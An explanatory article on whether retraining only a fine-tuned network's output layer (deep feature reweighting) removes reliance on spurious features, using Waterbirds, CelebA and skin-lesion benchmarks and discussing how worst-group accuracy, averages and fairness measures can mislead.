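# Whether retraining only the output layer removes bias from fine-tuned neural networks

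## What does retraining only the output layer change, and what does it leave alone?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on one dataset and training it further on a second, usually smaller one, for a particular task. To sort photographs of birds, for example, people usually start with a network that can already classify ImageNet, a general collection of more than a million labelled photographs, rather than with random weights, and continue training it on the bird photographs. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras software library, recommends a very low learning rate for this step so that the existing weights change only slightly.

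Fine-tuning saves data and computing time, but the network also learns regularities in the smaller dataset that have nothing to do with the task. If nearly every waterbird in the photographs floats on water, the network may use water as evidence of a waterbird and misclassify a duck in a field. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite a medical example in which networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

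The same paper proposed deep feature reweighting, a repair that takes little compute. It keeps every layer but the last fixed and fits a new last layer on a small dataset where the misleading cue is no longer correlated with the label. "Robustness" in the paper's title describes the predictions. Whether the repair also removes the bias from the network is a separate question that depends on which weights the repair changes.

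### The encoder and the output layer

Most classifiers of this kind split into two parts:

f(x) = W h(x) + b

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The encoder h is the whole network except its output layer, and it turns x into a vector of numbers, the representation h(x). For ResNet-50, the image network that most of this research uses, the vector has 2,048 entries. The output layer consists of W, which holds a row of 2,048 weights for each class, and b, which holds one number for each class. (Engineers call b the "bias term", an unrelated use of the word.) The equation gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the same equation to point out that the output layer only computes a weighted combination of the encoder's features.

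With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, which is (w₁ − w₂)·h(x) + (b₁ − b₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of W. So the prediction depends on where the representation falls along a single direction in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Retraining the output layer picks a new direction and a new threshold along it.

The output layer is a very small part of the network. In fchollet's example, a classifier of cats and dogs, it has 2,049 of the model's approximately 20.9 million parameters, or roughly one in ten thousand.

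Training no longer updates the weights of a frozen encoder, so the same photograph produces exactly the same vector, and the same activations in every earlier layer, before and after the repair. Kirichenko and colleagues run all the images through the fine-tuned network once, save the vectors, and fit a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to them without using the encoder again. Before fitting, they rescale each entry of the vectors to zero mean and unit standard deviation, but this is a linear operation that the output layer's W and b could absorb.

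The repair leaves the encoder unchanged by design, so comparing the encoder before and after will always show no difference. The repair also cannot separate two photographs if the encoder gives them the same vector, because they get the same scores whatever W and b are. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes the same limit when a general-purpose network is adapted to medical images. Training only a linear output layer cannot realign the representations to the new domain, and it gave the lowest validation score of all the strategies compared. Those networks had not been through biased fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence about bias.

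### When a frozen encoder still changes

Batch normalisation layers, which many image networks such as ResNet-50 contain, can change even when only the output layer is being retrained. These layers subtract a mean from the activations passing through them and divide by a standard deviation. In training mode, they compute both statistics from the current batch of images and use each batch to update running averages for use at test time. These updates don't depend on gradient descent, so they continue even when gradients are switched off.

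Software libraries differ in whether freezing a batch normalisation layer also stops its running mean and variance from updating. PyTorch's documentation page *Autograd mechanics* treats freezing parameters and switching the model to evaluation mode as separate steps, and the user is responsible for both. An answer in the forum thread *BatchNorm with requires_grad=False and training=True in Validation* confirms that the running statistics keep updating in training mode even with gradients off. In Keras, freezing the layer also puts it into inference mode, so the statistics stay fixed. Someone used to Keras can therefore freeze an encoder's weights in PyTorch but leave its batch normalisation statistics updating.

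If batch normalization runs in training mode while the output layer is retrained, each photograph's representation depends on the other photographs in its batch. The stored averages also drift towards the retraining data, which by design has a different mix of images from the original training set. The effect can be large. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) reports a model, trained with one image per processor, that did very poorly at test time with stored statistics and significantly better with statistics from the test batch, on the same weights. Computing the representations once in evaluation mode and saving them avoids the problem. Comparing only the trainable weights before and after retraining would miss these changes, so it is safer to run a few fixed images through the encoder both times and compare their representations.

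### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of each type on the matching background. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting counts.

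| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird is the core feature, which the label depends on. The background is the spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Each cell of the table is a group, containing all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write a group as a pair g = (y, a) in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where y is the label and a is the spurious attribute. They note that researchers have studied the same problem under several other names, such as shortcuts, dataset bias and simplicity bias.

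Which feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, training a network to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Its accuracy on the worst group was 77.4%, against 93.2% for a network trained on balanced data. The network therefore relied on the bird, so the problem isn't limited to spurious backgrounds.

Now consider a rule that ignores the bird and reads off the background. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95%, and it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Average accuracy hardly registers the failure. Worst-group accuracy does, because it is the lowest of the accuracies computed for each group separately:

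worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(prediction is correct | example belongs to g)

The background rule scores 95% on the average and zero on this measure.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pushes a network partway towards that rule. It minimises the average loss over the training images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that average. Ye and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't refer to the spurious attribute, so the network will rely on that attribute if it is the easier feature to learn. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst group. On the training images, the same network had 100% accuracy in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

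They could measure it because they controlled how the images were made. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear over land and half over water, which leaves enough rare cases to count. For the average, they weighted the groups back to their training proportions, so the same network can average 97.3% and score only 60.0% on its worst group. Real test data is seldom balanced this way. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that test sets often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so average accuracy overstates how well a model generalises. Hill and colleagues also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong, so a small part of the remaining error in any group may come from the dataset.

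### Three things people call bias

A spurious correlation like the one in Waterbirds need not involve people. In MultiNLI, another common benchmark, the model must classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which appears far more often in the contradictions.

Unequal error rates across protected groups, such as men and women, are a different problem from reliance on a spurious feature, though the two can occur together. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Gender is both the spurious feature and the protected attribute here, so reducing the network's reliance on it should also narrow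 the gap in error rates. But error rates can also differ because one group's photographs are blurrier or because the encoder never learned to tell its members' features apart. In those cases, there may be no badly weighted feature for a new output layer to correct.

The third complaint is that outputs favour some classes. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set, and a network can learn to favour "landbird" whatever the background. Changing b is a simple way to correct part of this, because it adds the same amount to a class's score for every input. It can't remove reliance on the background, which lies in W.

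Balancing the classes doesn't remove the spurious correlation either. Suppose someone discards landbirds at random until 1,113 remain, as many as there are waterbirds. About 1,057 of those will be on land and 56 on water, so the background still predicts the label 95% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish balancing the classes from removing the correlation when they compare their method with earlier work that retrained output layers on class-balanced data. In MultiNLI, the classes are equal in size from the start, yet negation words still mislead networks.

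### Three questions inside one

Asking whether a new output layer removes bias runs together three questions, which call for different evidence.

Whether the biased fine-tuning left the core concept readable in the encoder's representation is settled before the output layer is retrained. The usual evidence is whether a linear probe, a linear classifier fitted to the representations, can tell the bird types apart on images where the background doesn't reveal the type. The probe's score needs a comparison, such as the score for an encoder trained on balanced data or for the pretrained network before any fine-tuning, which may already have been able to distinguish a duck from a sparrow. Another test is to delete the spurious feature from the test images and measure how well the original network classifies them, but the result is harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on images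 with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the misleading cue. They point out that a blacked-out top half can still act as a cue, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank looks more like a 1.

A network can represent bird type well and still give it little weight, so a separate question is whether the new output layer makes the predictions rely on it. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction between acquiring a representation and using it in the final prediction. Answering this question requires behavioural evidence, such as worst-group accuracy on images that neither round of training used, or how often the prediction flips when someone changes the background behind the same bird. The question partly overlaps with the one about readability, since a probe for bird type and a new output layer are both linear classifiers on the same vectors.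 A repair that works in every group therefore also shows that bird type was readable. If the repair falls short, we still don't know whether it was readable, because the retraining set may have been too small, or the encoder may hold bird type in a form that no linear layer can read.

Retraining only the output layer leaves the encoder frozen, so any information the encoder held about the spurious feature stays in the representation. Measuring how much it held requires background labels and a probe trained to predict land or water from the representation. Worst-group accuracy can't replace this test, because an output layer can ignore information that is still there. This matters most to someone who fits a new output layer to the same encoder for another task, since nothing in the earlier retraining prevents the new layer from using the background again.

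## How can a new output layer correct a biased output?

Ordinary training fits the output layer's weights to photographs in which the bird and background nearly always match. Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits those weights on photographs in which the background no longer predicts the label.

### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the full training set in the ordinary way. This step needs no group labels.
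2. Discard the output layer and keep the encoder.
3. Run a held-out set (images that played no part in step 1) through the encoder and save the representations. This set does need group labels.
4. Draw a balanced subset: keep every example of the smallest group, plus a random sample of the same size from each of the other groups.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the subset, with an L1 penalty on the weights.
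6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times with fresh random samples and average the ten sets of weights. The average is the new output layer.

With two classes, write yᵢ = +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let zᵢ be the rescaled representation of image i. Step 5 then looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first sum, over the images, is the usual loss for logistic regression. An image well on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to the sum, while one on the wrong side adds more the further it is from the boundary. Balancing the groups changes which rules make this sum small. Classifying images by their background gives the wrong answer for only 5% of the original Waterbirds training images, but for half of a balanced subset.

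The second sum, over the entries of the representation, is the L1 penalty. Its strength, λ, is the only setting that needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues split the held-out set in two, fitted the layer on one half with each of seven strengths, and kept the strength that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the layer on the whole held-out set.

The loss is convex, so it has no separate local minima and the result doesn't depend on where the search starts. Discarding the old output layer therefore doesn't make the result worse.

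Step 6 averages the weights of the ten classifiers into a single linear layer, which gives the same scores as averaging the classifiers' scores. Repeating the fit uses more of the data, since each subset leaves out many examples from the larger groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with the average of three, and further repeats added little.

Repetition doesn't add images to the smallest group, though. A balanced set drawn from the Waterbirds training images would contain at most 224 images, because only 56 show waterbirds on land. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that very few usable samples can remain when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong.

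### Why sparse weights help

The balanced subset of Waterbirds has about 500 images, and the output layer has 2,048 weights. With more weights than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling of the images, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the retraining set therefore doesn't show that the layer will classify new images correctly.

Chance correlations make this worse. Even if none of the 2,048 entries were related to bird type, about 5% of them, or roughly 100, would still show a correlation with the label stronger than 0.088 in a sample of 500 images. An unrestricted fit will use those entries.

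The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss per unit of weight, even when the weight is close to zero. An entry therefore gets a nonzero weight only if using it reduces the first sum by more than the penalty adds, and many entries end up with a weight of exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty adds the squares of the weights. Moving a weight slightly away from zero then adds almost nothing to the loss, so nearly every entry keeps some weight.

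Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that when most features are irrelevant, the number of examples needed to learn well with L1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, while with L2 there are problems where it grows at least in proportion to that number. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the error under L1 stayed low even with 1,000 features, but the error under L2 rose quickly towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

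Ng's result applies when a small number of features is enough. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this for a neural network, which could spread information about bird type across all 2,048 entries. Kirichenko and colleagues found in experiments that L1 helps moderately. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it on Waterbirds, and 88.3% and 86.0% on CelebA. Before retraining, it was 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on sparsity. They used L2 when they retrained on as many as 45,000 ImageNet images, far more than the number of features.

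The shortage of examples is also a reason to discard data from the larger groups in step 4, rather than keep everything and multiply the loss on the rare examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compares the two approaches for rare classes, using the ratio δ of features to examples, which is about 4 in the Waterbirds case. It cites earlier theory showing that when δ is above 1 and a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, weighting the loss doesn't change the classifier that training eventually reaches. Roughly, a classifier that gets every example right by a wide margin has almost no loss left to reweight. Subsampling still works in that case.

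When δ is below 1, Stromberg and colleagues find that weighting does better than subsampling, because throwing away examples pushes δ up. But the weight has to be larger than people usually make it. The conventional choice is the ratio r of the common class to the rare one. For a simplified model with Gaussian features and squared loss, they derive

best weight = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

where π is the rare class's share of the data. If π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the conventional weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. Once δ exceeds 2π, no weight makes the two classes' error rates equal. DFR on Waterbirds is far beyond that point, although its L1 penalty means that the theory doesn't apply to it exactly.

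### A worked example

A toy example shows what the new weights do. Suppose the representation has two entries, a core reading c and a spurious reading s. The core reading is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird. The spurious reading is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The two classes are equally common. In the training data, c matches the label 90% of the time and s matches it 95%, and the two readings err independently.

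Because the readings are independent given the label, their evidence adds up on the log-odds scale:

log [P(waterbird | c, s) / P(landbird | c, s)] = c · ln(0.90/0.10) + s · ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.197c + 2.944s

With enough training data and no penalty, logistic regression learns these weights. For a waterbird on land that the encoder represents correctly, c = +1 and s = −1, so the total is 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747 and the network predicts a landbird. Because the weight on s is larger, the network misclassifies every image whose background conflicts with the label and classifies the rest correctly.

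This layer does use the bird, since its weight on c is three quarters of its weight on s. But the bird only affects the network's confidence, which is 99.4% when the two readings agree and 67.9% when they conflict, and never changes its answer. When the readings conflict, the background is right 67.9% of the time, and no other rule based on c and s has a higher average accuracy on this data, so training has not gone wrong in any ordinary sense.

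Next, we fit the layer again on data with equal groups. The background now matches the label half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Balancing the groups doesn't change how often the encoder identifies a bird correctly, so the weight on c stays at 2.197. The network now predicts the label that c indicates and is right 90% of the time in every group.

| | Share of training data | Original layer | New layer, c right 90% of the time | New layer, c right 60% of the time |
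|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with label | 95% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Background disagrees with label | 5% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Average on the training mix | | 95% | 90% | 60% |

The new output layer lowers average accuracy on the training mix from 95% to 90% because it no longer uses the background, which was useful evidence there. Average accuracy likewise fell in Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network, from 98.1% to 94.2%, as accuracy on the worst group improved.

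In the last column of the table, c is right only 60% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the repaired network scores 60% in every group. No output layer can do better in the worst group, because the only other information in the representation is the background.

Before the repair, however, the networks with the poor and good core readings make identical predictions. Both follow the background and score zero on the worst group. We therefore can't tell from a low worst-group accuracy how much a new output layer can recover. Kirichenko and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the settings of the first training run on Waterbirds. Retraining the output layer raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0% and another's from 76.5% to 89.5%.

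Retraining the output layer also changes what the network's probabilities mean. In the example with the better core reading, the new layer is 90% confident about every image, which is correct for a population with equal groups. In the original mix, the bird reading is right 99.4% of the time when it agrees with the background and only 32.1% of the time when they conflict, so 90% is too low in the first case and much too high in the second. Anyone who uses the probabilities, and not just the predicted class, has to decide which population those probabilities should describe.

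### Why the bird and the background must be separable

The example assumed that the encoder delivers the two readings separately. Real representations don't come with labelled entries, so Kirichenko and colleagues looked for indirect evidence on Waterbirds. They took a network after ordinary training and gave it three versions of each test image: the full photograph, the bird on a plain background, and the background without the bird. They then compared the scores for one class, which researchers call logits. To a good approximation,

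score(full photograph) ≈ score(bird only) + score

They named this logit additivity. The scores for the full photographs followed the bird-only scores more closely than the background-only scores, even though this kind of network does badly on unusual backgrounds. As in the toy example, the network relies substantially on the bird but gives the background enough weight to override it in many of the photographs where the two conflict.

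The repair works only if the bird's and background's contributions are nearly additive, because a linear layer can only add up contributions. If the bird's contribution is the same on water and on land, the layer can reduce the background's contribution and leave the bird's alone. If the encoder instead supplied s and the product c × s, which records only whether bird and background match, the information about the bird would still be there, since multiplying the two entries gives c. But a linear layer can't multiply them, so on balanced data it would do no better than guessing.

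A milder problem arises when one entry mixes the core and spurious features. According to *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026), this entanglement limits DFR, because keeping such an entry keeps some of the spurious correlation and dropping it loses some of the core information. But the output layer can sometimes use another entry to cancel the spurious feature. If one entry holds c + s (core plus spurious) and another holds s, weights of +1 and −1 recover c exactly. A nonzero weight on a background entry therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on the background, since the weight may be cancelling the background out of another entry. Entanglement remains a problem when no other entry can cancel the spurious feature, or when there are too few examples to estimate the right weights.

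*Deep Attention Reweighting* proposes changing the step just before the output layer. Networks such as ResNet-50 compute each feature at many positions in the image and then average the values, which blends the bird's region with its surroundings. The method replaces this average with a learned weighting of positions, trained together with the new output layer. This should help most when the core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image, as in Waterbirds. It is less clear how it could help with a feature like gender in CelebA, which isn't confined to one region of a face.

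Logit additivity only describes the representation along the direction that the old output layer uses, so it can't show that other directions are additive too. But the repair doesn't require full additivity. One direction is enough if a single threshold along it separates waterbirds from landbirds on both backgrounds.

### Earlier and lighter repairs

Retraining only the output layer began as a way to improve accuracy on rare classes. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied datasets where some classes have over a thousand images and others have five. Networks trained on such data do poorly on the rare classes, and it was unclear whether the encoder or the output layer caused this. They trained networks with several ways of sampling the images, froze the encoders, and fitted new output layers with every class equally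 likely to be sampled. Ordinary sampling, with no correction for rare classes, produced the best representations. With those representations, adjusting only the output layer outperformed more elaborate methods.

Kang and colleagues also found a correction that needs no retraining. After ordinary training, classes with more images tend to have longer rows of weights in W, which raises their scores. Dividing each row by its own length raised to a power between 0 and 1 makes the lengths more equal. In a related version, they learned one scaling factor per class and left everything else fixed.

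These lighter repairs suit rare classes but not spurious features. Rescaling a row multiplies its weights on the bird and on the background by the same factor, so the background keeps the same influence relative to the bird. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried the learned scaling factors on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from the original network's 74.9% to 40.0%. Kang and colleagues' method of retraining the whole output layer reached 74.5%. It could have shifted weight from the background to the bird, but it balanced the classes rather than the groups and reused the original training images.

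*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) finds that class-balanced retraining of the output layer improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage of training has already corrected for class frequency. It also cites work showing that two-stage methods can change calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

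Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, applied the idea to groups within a class. They asked whether the bias is in the encoder or the output layer. The groups formed reasonably distinct clusters when the representations were plotted in two dimensions, and the scores of the rare groups were shifted in a consistent way. Both observations suggested that the encoder was usable. They tested two corrections that were competitive with methods that change the training itself. The first retrains the output layer after subsampling the dominant groups. The second, threshold correction, leaves all the weights unchanged and moves the cut-off between the classes by a different amount for each value of the spurious feature, chosen on validation data.

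The toy example shows why threshold correction can work. With the original weights, images on water score 5.141 if the bird reading is +1 and 0.747 if it is −1. Both scores are above zero, so the network classifies both as waterbirds. Raising the cut-off to 2.944 for images on water separates the two, and lowering it to −2.944 does the same for images on land. The predictions then match those of the retrained layer, with 90% accuracy in every group. Like DFR, this method relies on the background shifting the score by the same amount whichever bird is in front of it.

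Threshold correction requires knowing the background of every new photograph, because the background determines which cut-off applies, whereas DFR requires it only for the retraining set. With threshold correction, a camera in the field could need a second classifier to identify backgrounds. In the CelebA task, the method would require knowing or guessing the gender of everyone in the photographs, and then applying a different standard to men and women.

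Menon and colleagues had retrained the output layer on part of the training set. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues argued for using held-out data instead, and added the L1 penalty and the averaging. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also proposed retraining the classifier on data not used in the first stage. Later variants, which Hill and colleagues compare, are designed to work without group labels.

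## How is such a repair evaluated?

Researchers usually judge a new output layer by how much it raises worst-group accuracy. The increase depends on which group they count as the worst, how they tuned the repair and how many test images the rare groups contain. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Their results support different conclusions depending on the measure.

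### A test on skin lesions

Le and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). A coloured patch is visible on the patient's skin in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones, so a network can treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. They used 16,359 of the photographs for fine-tuning, then retrained the output layer on 240 others, 60 from each group.

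DFR needs examples of every group, but the archive had no malignant lesions with patches. Le and colleagues therefore added patches to 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing. The table gives mean test accuracies over five runs.

| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
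| Malignant, patch (constructed) | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Average, as reported | 90.12% | 87.43% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.38% to 85.84%. They pick the group with the lowest accuracy before the repair and follow it afterwards. But after the repair, a different group has the lowest accuracy: benign lesions without a patch, at 77.72%. Using the lowest group accuracy each time, as most papers do, gives a rise of 13.3 points rather than 21.5. Malignant lesions with patches started almost as low as the chosen group, at 65.00%, and following them would have given a rise of 33.6 points.

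In the two groups without patches, the network's errors cannot be caused by a patch. Accuracy there rose by 21.5 points on malignant lesions and fell by 16.6 on benign ones, so the mean of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Lowering the threshold for predicting "malignant" would produce this pattern, and such a shift would be unsurprising because malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images but half of the retraining set. Much of the headline gain may therefore come from correcting a bias towards the common class rather than from reducing reliance on patches.

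The shift also lowers precision, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. Precision here is the share of lesions called malignant that really are malignant. Calculated from the group sizes and accuracies, it fell from about 87% with the original network to about 67% after DFR. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A clinic might accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, but it would have to weigh the two errors itself. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, points out that worst-group accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally.

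### Three averages from the same predictions

Le and colleagues also ran DFR on Waterbirds, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%. Their average accuracy rose too, from 91.17% to 93.53%, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' average had fallen. Most of this disagreement comes from how the groups are weighted in the average. The next table shows the average of Le and colleagues' group accuracies under three sets of weights.

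| Weights | Waterbirds, before and after | Skin lesions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training set | 98.1% → 95.3% | 93.1% → 86.0% |
| Share of the test set (as reported) | 91.2% → 93.5% | 90.1% → 87.4% |
| Equal for all four groups | 88.9% → 93.6% | 80.9% → 89.5% |

On skin lesions, the repair either lowers the score by 7.1 points or raises it by 8.6, depending on how the groups of images are weighted. Weighting them by their share of the training set suits a network that will be used on the same mix of images. It also gives no weight to malignant lesions with patches, because the training set had none.

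The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* weights all groups equally in its main measure, on the grounds that this makes no assumption about which groups matter more, although equal weights don't describe any real population of patients. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also weights its four groups equally and calls the result mean accuracy. Its "worst" accuracy takes the lowest group accuracy for each attribute, such as sex or race, and then averages over the attributes, which can hide a very poor result for one of them.

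### Group labels used for tuning

A method that trains without group labels can still depend on them for choosing its settings and deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with an ideal rule that always picks the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was 15.0 points lower than the ideal rule's on average, and 30.9 points lower on a set of chest X-rays.

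One rule that needs no group labels is to stop training when the accuracy of the worst *class* is highest. This lowered the result by only 1.8 points on average. The rule works when the network's worst group lowers the accuracy of a whole class. A rare group inside a large class has less effect on that class's accuracy, which may be why the drop was larger on CelebA (5.0 points).

DFR normally uses group labels for both fitting and tuning. Yang and colleagues withheld them from both steps, so they balanced classes instead of groups. DFR then reached 73.7% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 88.3% with group labels, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

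### How noisy are small groups?

The CelebA test set has 19,962 photographs, but only 180 of them show blond men. If a network classifies 90% of such photographs correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 180) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so a 95% interval extends about 4.4 points either way. Two methods that differ by 2 points on this group may be equally good.

Taking the lowest measured group accuracy adds a downward bias, because it selects the group whose result chance lowered the most. If a network has a true accuracy of 90% in all four groups and each group has 180 test images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 87.7%. This is a reason to follow one group, as Le and colleagues did, provided that the researchers choose it before they see the test results.

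Repeating the experiment with new random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs, but it doesn't remove the problem, because every run uses the same 180 photographs.

Validation sets are often smaller still. In most of its experiments, the *Reproducibility study* allowed 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is of little use for comparing settings. For a set of online comments, *WILDS* dealt with the shortage of examples by tripling the test set and dropping one identity group that had too few.

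### Measures for protected attributes

When the attribute is gender or race, researchers often ask how far error rates differ between people rather than how low the worst one is. Write a for the protected attribute, y for the true label and ŷ for the prediction. Equalised odds requires

P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0, y) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1, y) for both y = 0 and y = 1

In CelebA, equalised odds means that blond men and blond women have the same chance of a "blond" prediction, and that men and women with other hair colours have the same chance as each other. The equalised-odds difference is the larger of the two gaps between men and women. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement, only covers people who are blond (y = 1).

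Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1). In the CelebA test set, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond, so a perfect classifier would miss demographic parity by 17.9 percentage points. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) omits the criterion for this kind of reason. Demographic parity makes more sense where the labels themselves record past discrimination, as hiring decisions might, because a classifier could then match every label and still discriminate. *NeuFair* (2024) calls demographic parity the weakest notion of fairness and equalised odds the strongest, but neither implies the other.

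Mao and colleagues retrained an output layer on group-balanced CelebA data, without an added fairness constraint, and the measures diverged widely. The overall error rates for men and women differed by only 2.0 points, but the equalised-odds difference was 20.7 points and worst-group accuracy was 73.2%. So few of the men are blond that mistakes on them hardly change the men's overall error rate. The equalised-odds difference was only 10.0 points on the training data, so measuring it there would have understated the disparity.

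A network can satisfy equalised odds perfectly while being right only 60% of the time in every group, so an evaluation also needs to report accuracy.

With two classes, we can calculate the equalised-odds difference from a table of group accuracies, and the attribute doesn't have to be a protected one. If we treat the patch as the attribute in Le and colleagues' test, the difference grew from 5.7 points before DFR to 18.1 afterwards. The repaired network's accuracy therefore depends more on whether a patch is present than the original's did.

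After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch for both benign and malignant lesions. This is also odd, because a network that takes patches as a sign of a benign lesion should do better on benign lesions with patches and worse on malignant ones. One possible explanation is that the added patches look slightly different from real ones. Every malignant lesion with a patch in the retraining set was an edited image, so the new output layer could have learned to treat signs of editing as evidence of cancer.

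### Inspecting weights and heatmaps

Le and colleagues examined the output layer's weights for signs that the model still relied on patches. After DFR, 96% of the weights were zero on skin lesions, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 entries in use, and 65% were zero on Waterbirds. They took this as a sign that DFR had discarded many irrelevant features. But the L1 penalty produces zeros by design, and when several entries carry the same information, it can keep one and drop the others. The count of zeros doesn't show whether the remaining entries respond to lesions or patches.

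One evaluation used class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that raised the score. The map's value at each position is the sum of the features' values there, each multiplied by its output weight. After DFR, the highlighted region moved from the patch to the lesion in some benign photographs. In others, the lesion was highlighted most strongly, but the patch was still highlighted.

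Maps of individual neurons suggested three kinds. Some neurons responded to patches or to irrelevant areas such as the image border, and DFR had given these zero weight. Some neurons with large weights responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch when one was present, and DFR kept some of these. Le and colleagues concluded that the network's reasoning could still be flawed even though its worst-group accuracy had improved.

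They also noted that the value of such attribution methods is disputed and that the maps might be inaccurate. They presented selected examples, so the maps don't show how common each kind of neuron is. A neuron that responds to patches may not affect the prediction, because another neuron can cancel it out. The *Reproducibility study* explains that a few reassuring heatmaps can't establish that a network ignores the misleading cue, since many images don't contain it.

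### Editing the input

A more direct test is to change only the cue in an image. If the prediction changes, the network was using the cue. Comparing groups of images is less conclusive, because benign lesions with and without patches may differ in other ways, such as lighting or the patient's age.

The simplest edit is to remove the cue. *ExMap* (2024) does this for Waterbirds by deleting the backgrounds from the test images, which also indicates how well a network recognises the bird alone. But the network was never trained on birds against blank backgrounds, so its accuracy may drop simply because the images are unfamiliar.

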